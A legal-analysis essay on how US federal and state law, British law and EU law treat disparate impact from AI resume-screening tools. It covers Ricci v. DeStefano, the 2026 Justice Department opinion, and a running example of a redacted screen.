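An employer that finds a better tool has to be careful about when it switches. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city's rules limited each promotion to the top scorers, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for the posts then open. After heated public hearings, the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

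The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. It held that discarding the results because of the race of the people who had succeeded was disparate treatment. The city could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for disparate impact had it used the results. The racial gap in pass rates was not enough, because an employer is liable only if its exam is not job-related or if it refuses an equally valid alternative with less impact. The city had hired a firm that based the exams on a job analysis, and the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused such an alternative. Justice Scalia agreed but wrote separately to raise the question of whether disparate-impact law is constitutional.

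Suppose recruiters see that the redacted screen has passed 28% of group A and 21% of group B, so they discard the shortlist and run a new prompt. Some people from group A lose places they had already won, much as in the New Haven case. The recruiters would need evidence that the old criteria were unjustified, in addition to the 0.75 ratio between the pass rates. An employer might have that evidence if it had penalised career gaps without checking whether they matter, but not if it had a good validation study.

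An employer is on safer legal ground if it waits until the next vacancy to change its screen. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that *Ricci* protects people who relied on an announced exam, some of whom had spent a lot of time and money preparing. Future applicants have no claim to last year's criteria. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), the Second Circuit rejected a *Ricci* claim from a white officer who missed a promotion after the department replaced its exam, even if the department had partly wanted more racially balanced results. The safest time to change a screen is before its first use. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair opportunity, regardless of race. An employer can do this by running a new screen on old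 applications and fixing it before using it on current applicants.

### Adjusting scores by group

Lowering the cut-off for group B until 112 of its applicants pass instead of 84 would give both groups a pass rate of 28%, but Congress banned this in 1991. Under 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), an employer may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for employers trying to avoid a disparate impact. The *Ricci* majority relied on it to reject one of the proposed alternatives, grouping similar scores together after seeing the results.

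Kim suggests that a resume score might not count as a test if the tool evaluates an applicant's history instead of answers to set tasks. But even where the ban doesn't apply, she expects courts to be hostile to any method that uses race to reach a fixed distribution of results, because it resembles a quota. Under the ban, an employer can still change the test itself, as long as the new version applies to everyone.

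### Whether a redesign is prevention or race-based action

Most of the useful alternatives fall between lowering a cut-off for one group and ignoring race altogether. A developer measures the gap in pass rates between racial groups, changes the tool to reduce it, and applies the new tool to everyone without looking at anyone's race. Lawyers disagree about whether that discriminates against the people who would have passed under the old tool.

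Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, concludes that deliberately putting a protected characteristic into the design is at least enough for a first showing of disparate treatment. Ho and Xiang (2020) reach a similar view of the Constitution in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warning that courts will probably see fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". Bent, Ho and Xiang all want to defend these techniques, and look to affirmative-action law for the defence.

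Under Title VII, that defence comes from *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). An aluminium company reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held 1.83% of its skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce. The Supreme Court allowed the plan because it opened jobs long closed to Black workers, did not unnecessarily harm white workers, and was temporary. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 and no such history of exclusion would struggle to meet that standard.

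Kim thinks that Bent, and Ho and Xiang, start in the wrong place. An employer needs a special justification only if it has discriminated, and in her view many redesigns do not discriminate. Her main argument is that there is no correct tool to use as a baseline, since even small choices, such as which records go into the training data, change who passes. An applicant who would have passed under one version therefore loses nothing they were entitled to when the employer picks another. She also relies on *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), in which the Eighth Circuit held that recruiting more widely to attract women and minorities does not discriminate against white men, who merely face more competition.

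Kim thinks the legality of a change depends on its details. An employer that drops an irrelevant high school activity after an audit shows that using it excludes Black applicants is removing an arbitrary barrier. An employer that lets software delete features until the racial gap disappears is on weaker ground, because its only reason for each deletion is to shrink the gap. She thinks courts could even accept some tools that use race when scoring applicants, which most other scholars treat as plainly unlawful.

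Kim has the better argument about criteria that the employer can criticise on their merits. If gaps do not predict performance, the employer would have a reason to ignore them whatever the racial figures were. The argument about baselines is less persuasive once a tool is in use, because the current tool is an obvious baseline and a plaintiff could show exactly who passed under it. *Maraschiello* helps the employer on that point, but it is one appeals court's view.

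Her article also came out a year before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. Black and colleagues respond that the case concerned the use of race in decisions about individual students, whereas a developer comparing two models makes no decision about any individual. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines themselves push employers into racial discrimination. The Supreme Court's ruling in the Montgomery County schools case may also affect how courts treat neutral policies with a racial aim.

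### Why redaction is legally safer

When a recruiter deletes every applicant's name, nobody's race affects how the employer treats them. The employer does not adjust scores by group label and need not aim for any particular result. A white applicant who would have passed with his name showing can complain only that the model stopped reacting to his name. Even Bent's theory hardly applies, because redaction can be designed without using a protected characteristic.

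The same blindness limits what redaction can do. Daniel Ho told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that blindness is "often" a "significantly inferior solution" to designing with group differences in view. In the running example, redaction leaves the impact ratio at 0.75, and the career-gap penalty behind the remaining disparity could be found only by comparing the groups' results.

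Redacting resumes can be legally riskier if an employer does it to close a racial gap in selection rates. An employer that tries all 256 combinations of resume sections and keeps the one with the best racial balance is using race to design the tool, even though the final tool doesn't use race as an input. An employer has a stronger case if it can give a job-related reason for each deletion. For instance, it might have removed employment dates because its own records showed that people with career gaps performed as well as everyone else.

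## Can unequal effects alone create liability?

The law on impact, job-relatedness and alternatives is based on the premise that an employer can break Title VII without meaning to, which the Trump administration rejects. If the administration is right, redaction becomes a much stronger defence, because an employer that hid every applicant's name is hard to accuse of choosing by race.

### How the federal government dropped the theory

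In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to the order, in a passage the Justice Department quotes, the doctrine can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups have different outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the decided cases. The Black police candidates in *Waisome* proved a statistically significant gap and still lost, and SEPTA kept its running test although few women passed it.

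The EEOC then closed charges that rested only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue the employer after the agency closes their charges, but they lack the EEOC's power to demand the employer's records before a lawsuit begins.

Under a June 2026 enforcement plan, EEOC staff are to put intentional discrimination first, on the ground that it is "more egregious", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected and pointed to the biases that AI hiring tools can contain.

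Meanwhile, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded on 9 June 2026 that they are unconstitutional under that interpretation (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026).

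Since then the EEOC has been withdrawing the rules and guidance that the lawyers attacked. On 6 July it rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines, according to Ogletree Deakins. The proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines went to the White House in October. The EEOC's agenda lists it as a final rule, according to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, so it may take effect without another round of public comment. Later that month the agency revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

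In December the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate a screen's impact ratio. They were still useful, and they are among the few documents the magistrate judge ordered Workday to hand over.

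Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would change the law less than it might seem. The EEOC acknowledges that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule and the validation standards are therefore advice that judges have chosen to follow, and judges could keep following it after a withdrawal.

### The argument against liability for effects alone

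The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the Constitution, which guarantees equal treatment by government but not equal results. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral law is not invalid merely because it burdens one race more than another. Title VII's main prohibition likewise covers discrimination "because of" race or sex.

The lawyers next argue that an employer that faces liability whenever its hiring results are unequal will be tempted to use race in hiring to even them out. The government may not discriminate by race or push private companies to do so on its behalf. So, in their view, a federal law that makes racial balancing the safest course is unconstitutional. Their main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam.

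In the running example of 1,000 applicants, an employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule by swapping just four applicants from group A for four from group B. This would be illegal, but the employer would still have an incentive to do it, because a validation study could be expensive, while the swap would be free and a rejected applicant would be unlikely to find out. Redaction makes the swap harder, since recruiters who see only masked resumes don't know whom to move.

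The lawyers go further and say that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, that would cover redacting resumes. On this view, an employer may hide names to find the best applicants, but it discriminates if it hides them to get fewer white people on the shortlist, even though it treats every resume the same way.

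They also rely heavily on Heriot (2020). *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* argues that almost any qualification an employer uses will disadvantage some group. This is probably true, and it is the best practical argument for reading the law narrowly. Comparing eight groups by race and sex on dozens of criteria will nearly always reveal a gap somewhere.

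The Office of Legal Counsel also rejects the view that only minorities can bring disparate-impact claims. It cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs don't face a higher burden in cases of intentional discrimination, and argues that the same reasoning applies to disparate impact. This could matter for AI screening, because many recent models favoured women and Black candidates when names were visible.

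### Three corrections to the test

The lawyers relied on constitutional avoidance rather than declaring the 1991 statute void. Under this rule of interpretation, a court that can fairly read a statute in two ways should choose the one that raises no serious constitutional doubt. On the lawyers' reading, unequal effects create liability only when they strongly suggest that the employer meant to discriminate. To reach this reading, the lawyers changed each of the three steps.

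They lowered the employer's burden of justification. A practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and liability is possible only if the practice has no plausible connection with the job. Many common practices start with a presumption in their favour: background checks, aptitude tests, knowledge tests, SAT scores, high school graduation requirements and blind auditions.

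Blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen, are the closest item on that list to a redacted resume. An employer could reasonably claim the same presumption for hiding names, though it probably doesn't need to, since hardly anyone would sue over missing names. It does need to defend how the model scores the remaining text, and the comparison is weak there because a description of someone's hobbies isn't a sample of the work, as an audition is.

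The lawyers would require a plaintiff to identify a specific practice and show that it, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap. For the case to go forward, the complaint would have to contain facts that make this plausible.

The plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative practice has less impact and serves the employer equally well, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. The reasoning is that a company probably wants the racial effect if it refuses a free and equally good alternative, but probably has an ordinary reason if the alternative is expensive or doubtful.

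The lawyers argue that the Uniform Guidelines fail all this because they treat a practice with an adverse impact as discriminatory until the employer validates it. The lawyers count 34 items of "essential" documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and they mention a 192-page manual that employers use to make sense of the rules. They have a point about the burden, since an employer whose vendor replaces the model twice a year can't produce 34 items of documentation each time. But simpler validation rules would address that complaint without removing the employer's duty to produce evidence.

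Age claims are unchanged. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons in a footnote that age is not a "suspect class", meaning a trait that makes courts examine government action with special suspicion, so disparate impact raises no comparable constitutional problem for age claims. The narrower test would, however, apply equally to a woman challenging a penalty for career gaps. The footnote's explanation makes that harder to justify, because courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones and most of the opinion's constitutional reasoning is about race.

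### Scalia, housing and voting rights

Justice Scalia, writing separately in *Ricci*, predicted that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. He said that Title VII puts a "racial thumb on the scales" by making employers consider the racial results of their policies. He also suggested that the doctrine might be saved by treating it as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel bases its reading on that suggestion.

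Scalia himself doubted the suggestion, writing that the statute is arguably too broad to fit that description. It gives employers no good-faith defence, and perhaps no defence even for good faith combined with reasonable hiring standards. If he was right, Title VII can't mean what the Office says it means, and the Supreme Court would have to either uphold the established test or strike it down.

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) is more helpful to the Office. The Supreme Court warned that basing liability solely on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", required a "robust" link between the policy and the disparity, and said that defendants must have leeway to explain their interests. It compared that leeway with business necessity under Title VII. But the Court was explaining why the Fair Housing Act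 allows disparate-impact claims, and it said the doctrine had always been properly limited. It did not suggest that plaintiffs had to raise an inference of intent.

The newest and most useful precedent for the Office is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which concerns section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that section to prohibit certain discriminatory results, and courts had applied it broadly for decades. In *Callais*, the Supreme Court held that section 2 creates liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. On 2 June 2026, a week before the Office's opinion, the Court also called the Constitution "colorblind" in an unsigned ruling, *Allen v. Milligan*.

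So the Court has recently read a statute about results as one about probable intent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a post by a supporter, treats the opinion as an invitation to reinterpret *Griggs* in the same way. The post predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid impact suits. A company sued on that basis would say it feared liability, and the court would have to decide whether the Constitution allows the government to create that fear.

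The Montgomery County schools case could come first, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests it may also affect employment law.

### The case for the established reading

The strongest reply is the text of the 1991 Act. Its three steps never mention intent, and the second requires the employer to prove its justification. Presuming that aptitude tests are job-related takes much of that burden off the employer. The Supreme Court did something close to this in *Wards Cove*, and Congress undid it two years later.

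Relying on *Wards Cove* also weakens the third correction. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the decision for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, with cost taken into account. But Congress told courts to apply the law as it stood before *Wards Cove*, so the Office is left with similar wording in *Watson* that a majority never joined.

Congress also showed in the age statute that it could write a lenient defence. That statute excuses an employer that relied on a "reasonable" factor other than age, while Title VII requires necessity. The Office answers that lawyers have long used "necessary" to mean useful or appropriate, and cites *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court read the word that way in the Constitution. That is a fair point about the word alone, but it is less convincing when the two employment statutes are compared, because the Office's reading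 would give both roughly the same defence.

The Office of Legal Counsel's treatment of Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers recipients of federal money, also weakens its position. The Justice Department moved in December 2025 to take disparate impact out of its Title VI rules, and the Office notes that Congress, "unlike" with Title VII, never amended Title VI to include the doctrine. By drawing that contrast, the Office concedes that Congress did write disparate impact into Title VII, the employment law.

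Duke Power lost *Griggs* despite a finding that it had no discriminatory purpose. The Office admits this but argues that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The facts did show that risk, but the Court said explicitly that good intent does not redeem a practice with unjustified effects.

The list of presumptively job-related practices shows the conflict, because it includes high school diplomas and aptitude tests, the two requirements that Duke Power lost its case over. Under the Office's test, the company's explanation that these requirements would improve its workforce might well be enough. The Office could reply that the timing of the requirements would still have made the company liable, but a plaintiff with that evidence would have a good disparate-treatment claim and little need for disparate impact.

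Pauline Kim, who defended redesigning biased algorithms, and Olatunde Johnson of Columbia Law School attack the opinion more broadly in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They say that Title VII does not demand racial proportionality and that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They are right about proportionality, since an employer whose test produces a large gap still wins if the test is job-related, unless the plaintiff finds a better one. *Ricci* is some evidence of pressure, but it concerns one city's decision, and the Supreme Court held that the city broke Title VII by giving in to that pressure.

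The opinion binds the EEOC, but judges don't have to follow it. Kim and Johnson say it deserves no special weight outside the executive branch, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports lawyers' view that it can't protect employers from private suits or state enforcement. Lower courts must follow *Griggs* and the 1991 Act until the Supreme Court or Congress changes them. The opinion is weak as an interpretation of the statute but stronger as a forecast of how the Supreme Court might rule, since the justices who decided *Callais* could take the same route with Title VII.

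### One redacted screen under both readings

Suppose the prompt for the redacted screen that passes 28% of group A and 21% of group B tells the model to mark down career gaps. Without that instruction, about 25% of each group would pass. The employer has no study linking gaps to performance.

| Question | Established reading | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an impact? | Yes, if the plaintiff ties the gap in pass rates to the instruction or the score | Yes, if the plaintiff isolates the instruction and excludes outside causes |
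| Can the employer justify the penalty? | Only with evidence that gaps matter in the job | Probably, by saying that it prefers recent experience |
| Is dropping the penalty a valid alternative? | The plaintiff may not need one | Only if it is clearly as effective and as cheap |
| What does redaction contribute? | Whatever it did to the pass rates | Evidence that the employer did not intend the gap |

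The employer should lose at the second step under the established reading, but would probably win that step under the Justice Department's. The plaintiff would then have to prove that ignoring career gaps works just as well. Nobody can prove that without performance records, so the employer would probably win the case.

The employer might win even earlier. It could argue that outside factors, illness or childcare, gave group B's applicants more career gaps, and that the screen merely recorded those gaps. *Griggs* weighs against that argument, because inferior segregated schools caused the difference in diplomas and the company still lost. It is unclear how far the Office's causation rule departs from *Griggs*.

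If the prompt asks only for the "best fit" and nobody can find what produces the gap, an applicant today can argue that the score is a single practice, or use the 1991 exception for processes whose parts can't be separated. The Office of Legal Counsel never mentions that exception. It insists that plaintiffs name a specific practice, which would be hard for someone who can't inspect the model. Even if a judge accepted the whole score as the practice, ranking resumes against a job description serves a business purpose.

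Some cases have the same result on either reading. If the gap arises because the model checks for a nursing licence, the employer wins. If the plaintiff proves that the model deducts points for netball when the job is managing an office, the employer is likely to lose, because even the Justice Department accepts liability for arbitrary barriers.

The Justice Department's lawyers treat an arbitrary practice as a sign of hidden intent, which makes sense if a manager chose it. They did not address practices that nobody chose. A language model can penalise netball even if every manager involved wanted a fair screen and redacted the names to get one. The penalty is then arbitrary but unintended, so a judge could find liability under the test's wording, although that would not fit the test's purpose. This will often happen with language models, since nobody chooses most of what they reward.

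Age is an exception because the opinion does not extend to it. A 58-year-old rejected by the same screen could still make the employer prove that it relied on a reasonable factor, without having to suggest prejudice against older workers. If courts adopted the Justice Department's reading, age claims could be easier to win than race claims in that respect, although Congress gave age weaker protection.

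For now, the outcome also depends on where the applicant takes the complaint. The employer in the example faces little risk from the EEOC. Its risk in court is about the same as before, and Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* advises employers to treat it that way. Crowell & Moring and the lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed expect the Justice Department's arguments to appear in future challenges to the doctrine. Workday, which still faces disparate-impact claims based on race and sex, could use them.

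Employers seem unsure how to respond. Dubravka Tosic, an economist who analyses employment data for lawsuits, told Bloomberg Government that companies should keep collecting data because they will need it if someone sues. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, said disputes over today's decisions are unlikely to reach court before Trump leaves office. But economists in the same report said fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years. An employer that redacts names but stops measuring pass rates by group will not know whether it has a disparity to defend.

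## How state, British and European law treat the same screen

The dispute in Washington concerns Title VII, but a rejected applicant may be able to use other laws. Many American states, Britain and the European Union have their own rules against neutral practices with unequal effects. This section compares those rules using the same screen as before, in which the employer redacts every resume and prompts the model to mark down career gaps, and 28% of group A and 21% of group B pass.

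### California

California has some of the most detailed rules on hiring software. Its regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) gives screening resumes for particular terms or patterns as an example. The regulations also expressly count anyone who screens applicants on an employer's behalf as an employer, an issue Judge Lin had to settle for Workday under federal law.

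The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". An employer may not use a proxy that discriminates, unless the employer has a defence. The definition doesn't specify how close the correlation must be. Attendance at a women's college surely qualifies. Career gaps are less certain. In the example, group B makes up 40% of the pool but 75% of the applicants with gaps (180 of 240). Whether gaps count as a proxy matters less because another provision covers any neutral means of selection that has an adverse impact, proxy or not.

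The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. California defines business necessity, whereas Congress did not. The practice must serve an overriding legitimate purpose, be necessary to the safe and efficient running of the business, and actually achieve its purpose. A hunch that career gaps are a bad sign would fall well short. An applicant who proposes an alternative, however, must show that it would work equally well.

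In California, either side can use anti-bias testing as evidence. A court can consider the testing's quality, scope, recency and results, and what the employer did about the results. It can also count a lack of testing against the employer, whereas federal law gives employers some reason not to test.

Redaction could qualify as one of the "similar proactive efforts" that the regulations mention alongside testing. But the effectiveness of those efforts also counts, so an employer that deleted names and never compared pass rates would have little evidence that redaction worked. The regulations also leave the whole screening process open to review for discrimination "notwithstanding any internal safeguards". The employer in the example could point out that redaction narrowed the difference in pass rates, but it would still have to justify the penalty for career gaps.

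California employers must also keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin. Any form that collects this data must be separate or detachable from the application, and employers must keep the data for four years, along with the data from the automated system. An employer that redacts every resume should therefore still be able to calculate most of its pass rates, and a plaintiff can request the data. The state has adopted the 1978 Uniform Guidelines as its own rule, so it should be able to keep using them if the EEOC withdraws them.

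### Illinois and New Jersey

Under a law in effect since 1 January 2026, an employer violates the Illinois Human Rights Act if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment or hiring, or if it uses zip codes, which may appear on a resume, "as a proxy" for protected classes, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*.

Redacting zip codes deals with the zip code rule almost completely, because the model can't then use them. A high school or former employer can still place an applicant in a particular neighbourhood, but the ban mentions only zip codes, so an applicant would have to challenge the use of those details under the effects rule. It is also unclear whether an employer uses zip codes "as a proxy" only when it intends to sort people by race, or whenever using them has that effect.

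Illinois employers must tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. The state proposed detailed rules for these notices in May 2026 and withdrew the proposal on 2 June, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), but the duty to give notice remains.

A second Illinois law, which the governor signed on 31 July 2026, covers all hiring practices, with or without AI. Employers will have to show that any criteria or methods with a discriminatory effect are job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB3777* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026), which also lists New Jersey, New York, California, Colorado and Minnesota among the states with disparate-impact rules.

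Two details of the new Illinois law would help someone challenging a redacted screen. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744* defines criteria or methods to include "groups of practices or policies". A plaintiff could therefore challenge the redaction filter, prompt, model and cut-off together, without first proving, as Title VII requires, that they cannot be separated. The law also lists family responsibilities as a protected ground. A father who lost points for three years at home with a disabled child could sue on that ground without having to argue that career gaps are a proxy for sex.

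New Jersey's rules, in force since 15 December 2025, follow Title VII's three steps but make the third easier for applicants. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) originally required an alternative to be "equally effective", but the Division deleted those words after the American Civil Liberties Union and the state bar association objected. Business groups complained that employers would have to adopt practices that worked less well. The Division replied that an alternative must still serve the employer's interest, though it may take somewhat more time or money. A rival screen that predicts performance very slightly less well but has much less disparate impact should therefore succeed in New Jersey, though a strict federal judge might reject it.

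Under New Jersey's rules, however, an applicant needs numbers such as selection rates to prove a disparate impact. Describing women they know who applied and were rejected isn't enough. The Division declined to make employers keep records of those rates.

New Jersey employers must take reasonable steps to check that a vendor's tool complies. The Division removed a draft example implying that these steps could protect an employer from liability for a discriminatory algorithm. Boudjalis (2026), in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*, reports that the Division's later guidance makes employers responsible for a vendor's tool regardless of who developed it. An employer that buys a screen with built-in redaction therefore remains responsible for it.

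### Disclosure laws in New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audit figures but sets no standard that the figures must meet. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, as the head of the enforcing agency told the city council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* (Mayuga, 2025). The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It does not cover age or disability.

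Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and still comply while using the screen. The published figure would, however, help anyone suing under another law. Redacting resumes does not change the audit duty, because the auditor measures the screen's results.

The published ratio can also be higher than the ratio at the employer's own cut-off. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose the scores in the example follow bell curves of equal width. Pass rates of 28% and 21% then mean that group B's average is about 0.22 standard deviations lower than group A's. About 54% of group A and 45% of group B would score above the median, so the published ratio would be 0.83, compared with 0.75 at the employer's cut-off.

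Few employers seem to have much to fear from New York City's Local Law 144 so far. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency enforcing the law has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

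Colorado has also settled for disclosure. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops that duty. It requires documentation and disclosure when a tool materially influences a decision such as hiring. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

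An applicant rejected by the redacted screen would have to rely on Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). An employer that redacts resumes would still have to make the new disclosures, because the model influences the decision even after redaction.

### How far state law is safe from Washington

An opinion interpreting Title VII does not change a state statute. Congress could override state AI laws, but the most comprehensive bill so far, a discussion draft from June 2026, would leave states free to regulate AI in employment, according to Epstein Becker Green.

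The Justice Department's constitutional argument is a greater threat. In the Colorado suit, the department alleged that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Equal Protection Clause (*Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*). Colorado repealed its law before a judge ruled on the point. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, California, Illinois and New Jersey could lose their rules, which also hold employers liable for unintended effects. For now, all three states can enforce them.

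Texas's AI law, by contrast, prohibits employers from using AI with the intent to discriminate. The law has been in force since January 2026, and Epstein Becker Green notes that disparate impact alone does not create liability under it. An employer whose only fault was failing to examine its AI's penalty for career gaps would not break the law, and its anonymised resumes would be good evidence that it did not intend to discriminate.

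### Britain

British law calls the equivalent of disparate impact indirect discrimination. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, it occurs when an employer applies to everyone a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The employer is liable unless it shows that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 19 contains no four-fifths rule. The same test covers sex, race, religion, age and disability, so older applicants don't get weaker protection than other groups, as they do in America.

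The leading case, *Essop v Home Office* (2017), concerned a test as hard to explain as a language model. The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could compete for certain promotions. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and those aged 35 or over at about 37% of the rate of younger ones. Each gap had a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance, but nobody could explain either. The Court of Appeal required the claimants to show why the test disadvantaged their group, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

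Lady Hale gave several reasons. The Act does not require an explanation of the disadvantage. The claimant has to prove a link between the practice and the disadvantage, often with statistics. The practice need not disadvantage every member of the group, and the employer can always try to justify it.

This is a large advantage for someone rejected by a language model, because no one may ever know which features lowered their score. The claimant can challenge the requirement to pass the screen and prove that group B passes less often, without explaining why. An American plaintiff would have more difficulty, because Title VII normally requires plaintiffs to identify a specific practice. Redaction would help the British employer at this stage only by narrowing the gap in pass rates. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the claimant failed for an unrelated reason.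 One of the Court's examples in *Essop* was a candidate who had not prepared for the test. In resume screening, the obvious example is a nurse without a licence.

The justification also has to be specific. In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), a police legal adviser in his sixties could not reach the top pay grade because it required a law degree, which he could not finish before he retired. The Supreme Court treated this as indirect age discrimination and sent the question of justification back to the tribunal. It said that a measure must be both appropriate and reasonably necessary, and that the tribunal should weigh its effect on the disadvantaged group against the employer's need. A general wish for well-qualified staff was not enough. For a penalty on career gaps, a tribunal would similarly need to ask which need it serves and whether a skills test would serve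 that need with less harm.

British courts treat a perfect proxy as direct discrimination, though the Equality Act does not use the word "proxy". Employers generally can't justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let pensioners swim free, at a time when women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council wanted to help people on low incomes. British law is therefore stricter than American law on an employer that didn't intend to discriminate but whose model reacts to something only women would write, such as "women's chess club captain". For looser proxies, such as netball or a career gap, the natural claim is indirect discrimination.

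Redaction can help a British employer when a tribunal chooses a remedy. If the tribunal finds indirect discrimination but accepts that the employer did not intend it, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it orders compensation. Evidence of redaction supports the employer's claim that it did not intend to discriminate, though the tribunal can still award compensation.

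### The European Union

EU directives on race, sex, religion, age, disability and sexual orientation use almost the same definition, and the British definition comes from them. If a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must objectively justify it by showing a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Member states write these rules into their own laws.

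The most useful European case on proxies is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), which concerned a neighbourhood as a possible proxy for ethnicity. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ had mounted the district's meters on pylons six or seven metres up, where customers could not read them, but elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres. The company said that people in the district tampered with meters. The Court of Justice of the European Union told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the practice was direct or indirect discrimination.

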